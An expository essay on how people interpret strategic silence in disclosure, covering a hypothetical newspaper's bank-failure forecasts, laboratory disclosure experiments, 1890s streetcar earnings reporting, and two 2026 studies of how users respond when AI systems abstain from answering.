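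Nobody can replay a bank run, but a newspaper could measure the effect of its silence by withholding some forecasts at random and revealing a year later which ones they were. Until then, depositors couldn't tell the random blanks from ordinary ones. If 20% of the banks with random blanks failed and 50% of those with ordinary blanks did, the silence alone would have raised the risk from 5% to 20%, and the further rise to 50% would show that ordinary blanks were also a sign of trouble at the bank. If both groups failed equally often, ordinary blanks would not be a sign of trouble. The experiment would put some sound banks at risk, which a newspaper trying to avoid runs might find hard to justify.

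### A parallel in what investors learn about profits

Frank Zhou's *Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* measures how slow learning by readers, in this case investors, affects companies' annual earnings forecasts. Zhou fits a model in which investors do not know how profitable a company is on average and work it out over several years. When Zhou reruns the model with investors who already know, companies' tendency to repeat last year's decision to forecast or stay silent falls by 17% to 27%. About 24% of companies would have decided differently, but the total amount of information reaching the market would have changed by only 3.9%.

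Investors in this model learn about profits, not about whether the manager knows anything. The closest equivalent for a depositor is learning how sound banks are on average, not *p*. Smith's result that this average doesn't affect silence assumed that readers knew what it was. Zhou told Knowledge at Wharton that when investors are too optimistic about a company, its manager has less room to surprise them with good news and so discloses less. Investors' beliefs change slowly, so the manager's decisions do too.

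For example, suppose a forecaster wants to make banks look good and *p* is 25%. The true soundness scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but depositors believe they are spread evenly from 20 to 100. When the forecaster is silent, depositors then estimate a score of 46.7 instead of 33.3, so an informed forecaster publishes 53% of its scores instead of 67%. As depositors learn the true range, the forecaster publishes more.

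Learning from a public record may also remain incomplete. In the same interview, Zhou described unpublished work on the roughly half of cases in which managers issue no earnings forecast. Investors seem to recognize that silence usually means bad news, but they still price the silent companies too high, and the companies' value falls when earnings come out.

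## How people read silence in experiments

It is hard to prove from market prices alone that investors pay too much for silent companies, because outsiders never see what a silent manager knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what each sender saw and can compare it with what the reader concluded. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used this method to test the simplest case of unraveling, in which senders always have the answer and can publish it for free.

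### Reporting or hiding a secret number

Jin and colleagues ran 23 sessions at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the players anonymously and drew a secret number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with every number equally likely. The sender saw the number and chose to report it or skip. The receiver saw the true number or a blank, then guessed the number in steps of one half. Everyone knew how the computer drew the numbers, that senders could not lie, and that a blank meant the sender had chosen to skip.

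If the secret number was *b* and the guess was *a*, the receiver earned

110 − 20 |*b* − *a*|^1.4

points, and the sender earned

110 − 20 (5 − *a*)^1.4.

A correct guess gave the receiver 110 points, and a guess that was off by two gave 57. The sender's points depended only on the guess. A guess of 5 gave the sender 110 points, a guess of 3 gave 57, and a guess of 1 lost the sender 29. Players exchanged their points for cash and left with $26.60 on average.

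If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would treat every blank as a 1. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s 81% of the time, but they reported only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s.

Most players got no feedback between rounds. The others saw the secret number, the guess and their own points after every round. Some players kept the same role throughout, while the rest switched roles at random.

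| Sessions | Players | Average hidden number | Average guess after a blank | Hidden number, last 15 rounds | Guess, last 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 114 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 120 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 90 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high, and they were still well off at the end. Senders expected these high guesses. In the fixed-role sessions, they believed receivers guessed 2.27 after a blank, which was almost exactly right, and a sender who expects that guess does better to hide a 2. Receivers understood senders less well. In the sessions without feedback, they thought senders reported about 27% of the 2s, but senders actually reported about 42%, so receivers overestimated how many blanks hid a 2.

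Players who switched roles could be shrewd as senders and naive as receivers in the same session. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because the receiver has to think hypothetically, working out what the sender would have done with each number she might have held.

Raising the stakes did not help receivers. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra guess, receivers fell 9.3% short of the best they could expect to earn, compared with 10.5% before, a difference well within chance. Seeing statistics on senders' past behavior did not help either. After round 45, players in the changing-role sessions saw how many times senders had reported and hidden each number, and they did not lower their guesses over the next five rounds. Five rounds is a short trial, but the result is discouraging for a newspaper that hopes to educate depositors with an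 annual table of what happened to the banks it was silent about.

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tried two other remedies in a 30-round game with two receivers for each sender. In one, the receivers could chat for a minute before guessing. In the other, the sender became a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither change made receivers significantly more skeptical. Senders with middling numbers also stayed silent too often, which reduced their earnings.

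Moviegoers seem to make a similar error. Jin and colleagues cite work by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo on films that studios do not show to critics before release. These films tend to be worse, but audiences do not fully infer this.

### The first silence and the hundredth

A depositor who sees her first blank is like a receiver in the early rounds. In the first 15 rounds, receivers in every kind of session guessed too high, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Feedback corrected this slowly. The error was still about 0.29 points in the middle 15 rounds, then fell to 0.03 in the last 15.

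By then, the average player with feedback had faced only about five blanks as a receiver. Receivers in the fixed-role sessions faced 15 or 16 blanks each without learning what was behind any of them, and in the last 15 rounds they were still guessing 0.59 too high. The important factor was whether receivers promptly found out what each blank had hidden. A depositor who has seen a hundred blanks but never checked what happened to the banks may interpret the next blank much as she did the first.

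Even a depositor who checks gets weaker feedback than Jin's players. She waits a year for each outcome, and if the bank survives, she doesn't learn whether the forecaster had expected it to fail.

The earlier model with soundness scores gives a rough idea of what a forecaster could gain from such readers. In the sessions without feedback, the average guess was about 40% of the way from the true average of the hidden numbers to 3, the average of all numbers. Jin and colleagues estimate that most individuals were close to either fully naive or not naive at all. So suppose that 40% of depositors ignore silence and go on estimating a bank at 50, while the other 60% draw the correct inference. If the forecaster cares about the average of all depositors' estimates, its threshold satisfies

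*T* = 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × *V*(*T*),

where *V*(*T*) is the true average score of the silent banks.

| Chance of ignorance (*p*) | Threshold if everyone reads silence correctly | Threshold if 40% ignore it | Chance that a silent forecaster is ignorant, if 40% ignore silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 28.6 | 0% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 29.6 | 3% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 40.2 | 45% |

Naive readers matter most when the forecaster rarely lacks a score. When some readers are naive, even a forecaster that always has the score can hide every score below 28.6. If all readers were careful, it could hide the same range if it lacked a score for 16% of banks.

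At *p* = 1%, the forecaster hides so many more scores that only 3% of its silences are due to ignorance, down from 10%. Careful depositors will notice that the hidden scores now include some better banks, so when the forecaster is silent about a bank, they will estimate its score at 15.9 instead of 9.1, while naive depositors will still estimate 50.

The 40% figure is imprecise. Guesses in half steps are compatible with many different beliefs, and Jin and colleagues' estimates for the sessions without feedback are consistent with anything from about 3% to 59% naivety. The researchers also attribute part of the error to confusion about the game and to some receivers' concern for the sender's earnings.

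### Senders who may not know the answer

The receivers in Jin's experiment could be certain that the sender knew the number. King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, ran laboratory markets in which the seller of an asset sometimes knew no more about its value than the buyers did. *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?* (Ueeda, 2001) reports that the asset was worth 15, 25, 35 and so on up to 85, with equal probability, and that trading lasted 50 periods. King and Wallin set the chance that the seller was uninformed at 0%, 10% or 30%.

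For these markets, the formula for possible ignorance predicts that silence is worth 15, the lowest value, when *p* = 0. When *p* is 10%, an informed seller should hide values of 15 and 25, and silence should be worth 29.2. When *p* is 30%, the seller should also hide 35, and silence should be worth 38.3.

Ueeda reports that the range of values sellers withheld widened as the chance of ignorance, *p*, rose, though it did not match the exact predictions. Sellers also kept quiet in 8 of the 34 cases where theory called for full disclosure. Withholding that starts above the predicted level and still rises with *p* is consistent with the table above if some buyers were naive. Ueeda's account covers what sellers disclosed but not what buyers paid, so it leaves open whether the price of assets whose sellers stayed silent rose with *p* as predicted.

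Ueeda describes a 1996 experiment by Chow and colleagues with 201 possible asset values. Even when disclosure was free, sellers stayed silent 41.7% of the time in the late rounds, apparently because some buyers kept bidding high for assets with no disclosed value. When buyers bid against each other, one credulous bidder can be enough to make silence profitable. Ueeda suspects that buyers' low pay, an average of $7.76 for three hours, gave them little reason to think hard. Low pay may be part of the reason, although raising the stakes tenfold didn't help Jin's receivers.

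Silence may also be easier to interpret when there are few possible answers. In an earlier experiment by King and Wallin with only three quality levels, sellers disclosed in about 96% of the cases where theory said they should. If so, a predictor's silence would be easier to interpret when it is asked whether a bank will fail than when it is asked for the bank's soundness score. But the number of possible values made little difference in the 16 markets that Ueeda ran, and Jin and colleagues found much the same behavior when they doubled the range of secret numbers to ten.

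*Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2014) describes an experiment in which a firm's silence is read by a business rival. Two firms sell in the same market, and each may or may not learn whether demand is high or low. When the firms compete on quantity, news of low demand leads the rival to produce less, so theory mostly predicts that a firm will publish low demand and hide high demand. When they compete on price, a firm wants its rival to expect high demand and charge more, so the prediction reverses.

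Players' disclosures reversed in the same way. The quantities and prices they then chose also largely fit the theory, which assumes each firm considers that a silent rival may either lack information or be withholding it. So the broad pattern of withholding information when silence could also mean ignorance appears in more than one kind of market, but there is less evidence that readers interpret silence correctly.

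### Streetcar companies with few excuses

Laboratory players risk only a few dollars, and people might reason more carefully with a company at stake. The American streetcar companies of the 1890s provide a test with much larger stakes, in which silence was unlikely to be due to ignorance or cost.

Streetcar companies knew their own earnings and could publish them almost for free in a supplement to the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, because the *Chronicle*'s subscribers paid for it. Local rivals and regulators would learn little from the figures, since they could already see how busy the streetcars were. The figures were also believable. Bourveau and colleagues find that reported earnings, relative to the capital invested, explain 58% of the variation in the companies' stock valuations.

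A quarter of the companies still kept quiet at first. Bourveau and colleagues attribute this to companies not yet having thought through how others would behave. Their estimates hold up when they allow for a common publishing cost, random differences in the benefits of publishing, and changes in competition and in companies' need for capital.

This explanation attributes the mistake to the senders and holds that investors had already learned from the railroads how to value a company that did not publish. In Jin's game, by contrast, the mistake was mostly the receivers', and senders hid their 2s because doing so earned them more. If streetcar investors were equally credulous at first, the early holdouts may have judged them correctly, and the later rush to disclose would reflect investors growing more skeptical. Learning by either companies or investors could produce the same sequence of disclosures.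 Comparing silent companies' stock prices with their true earnings would help distinguish the two.

In both settings, people moved toward the predicted outcome when they played repeatedly and could see the results, but a depositor may have to act on the first blank she sees.

### AI systems that decline to answer

Two experiments from 2026 examine how people respond when an AI system abstains, though both focus on how abstention affects the answers and advice the system does give. If an AI abstains when it is unsure, the answers it gives should be more reliable. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users believe this.

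In one experiment, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and physics, with responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. One group always got an answer. Two groups saw 2 refusals among the 18 responses, and two groups saw 4. At each refusal rate, one group saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer, and the other also saw a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers given were false.

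Participants rated true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones on a five-point scale. But they did not judge a system that sometimes refused to be more accurate, or more confident, in the answers it did give than a system that never refused. They took a refusal as a sign of doubt about that one question, not as a sign that the system chose its other answers carefully.

The result shows that people do not assume a system is answering selectively because it refuses a few times. Participants were right about these systems, whose answers were false half the time however often they refused. The result therefore does not show that people would miss real selectivity if they could observe it.

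Participants also preferred a false answer to none, even though they could partly tell which answers were false. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when there were two refusals, but had no significant effect when there were four. The researchers had assigned the reasons regardless of what the AI knew. A newspaper could print the same reasons to disguise concealment as ignorance, and readers might be less annoyed if it did so rarely.

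In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people follow the advice they do get. Participants in this preregistered experiment made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

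Of 600 recruits, 455 passed the attention and comprehension checks. For 213 of them, the AI gave advice on every decision. The other 242 read that the AI would give advice when it judged its input to be beneficial. For this group, it displayed "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option, and the researchers recorded how often participants followed the advice.

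| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by about 15 percentage points among self-rated experts. It lowered acceptance by about 5 points among everyone else, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how well they chose before seeing advice.

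Much of the gain among self-rated experts came from avoiding a decline in how often they took advice. When their initial choice was poor, those who always received advice took it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those who experienced abstentions, the rate rose from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to people no longer having to weigh every recommendation against their own judgment. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale. But the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

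Greater trust in a selective adviser does not seem to be the explanation. Abstention did not significantly raise self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations relative to other participants', although the instructions had described the AI as selective. As in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, silence did not noticeably improve people's opinion of the answers that were given.

### What people infer about the missing answer

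A depositor mainly needs to know what she can infer about her bank from the blank, and neither AI experiment measured that kind of inference. Nahar and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with a refusal and how confident the AI seemed. Wolczynski and colleagues measured whether people accepted later advice. In both experiments, the researchers decided when the AI would abstain without regard to what its answer would have been, so its silence carried no information about the question and was not a way to hide bad news.

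A participant who believed the instructions in the financial experiment might even have found a blank reassuring. If the AI advises only when its input would help, its silence suggests that the participant's choice needs no correction.

Of these experiments, only those with human senders show what readers concluded about the withheld information, and they may be a poor guide to how people read an AI's silence. Jin's receivers knew exactly what the sender stood to gain from silence, yet they were too trusting. People may trust a system with no obvious motive even more, or they may suspect a motive that does not exist, as some users did when Google's AI Mode would not say who won the 2020 election.

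Researchers could test this directly with the bank example. They would tell all participants that 5% of banks fail and that the newspaper never prints "will fail". They would tell some participants that the AI lacks an answer for half of all banks, and others that it lacks one for a tenth. They would then pay participants for accurate estimates of the chance that a bank with no forecast will fail. The correct estimate is 9.5% for the first group and 34.5% for the second. In both groups, people who ignore silence would say 5%, and people who always assume the worst would say close to 100%.
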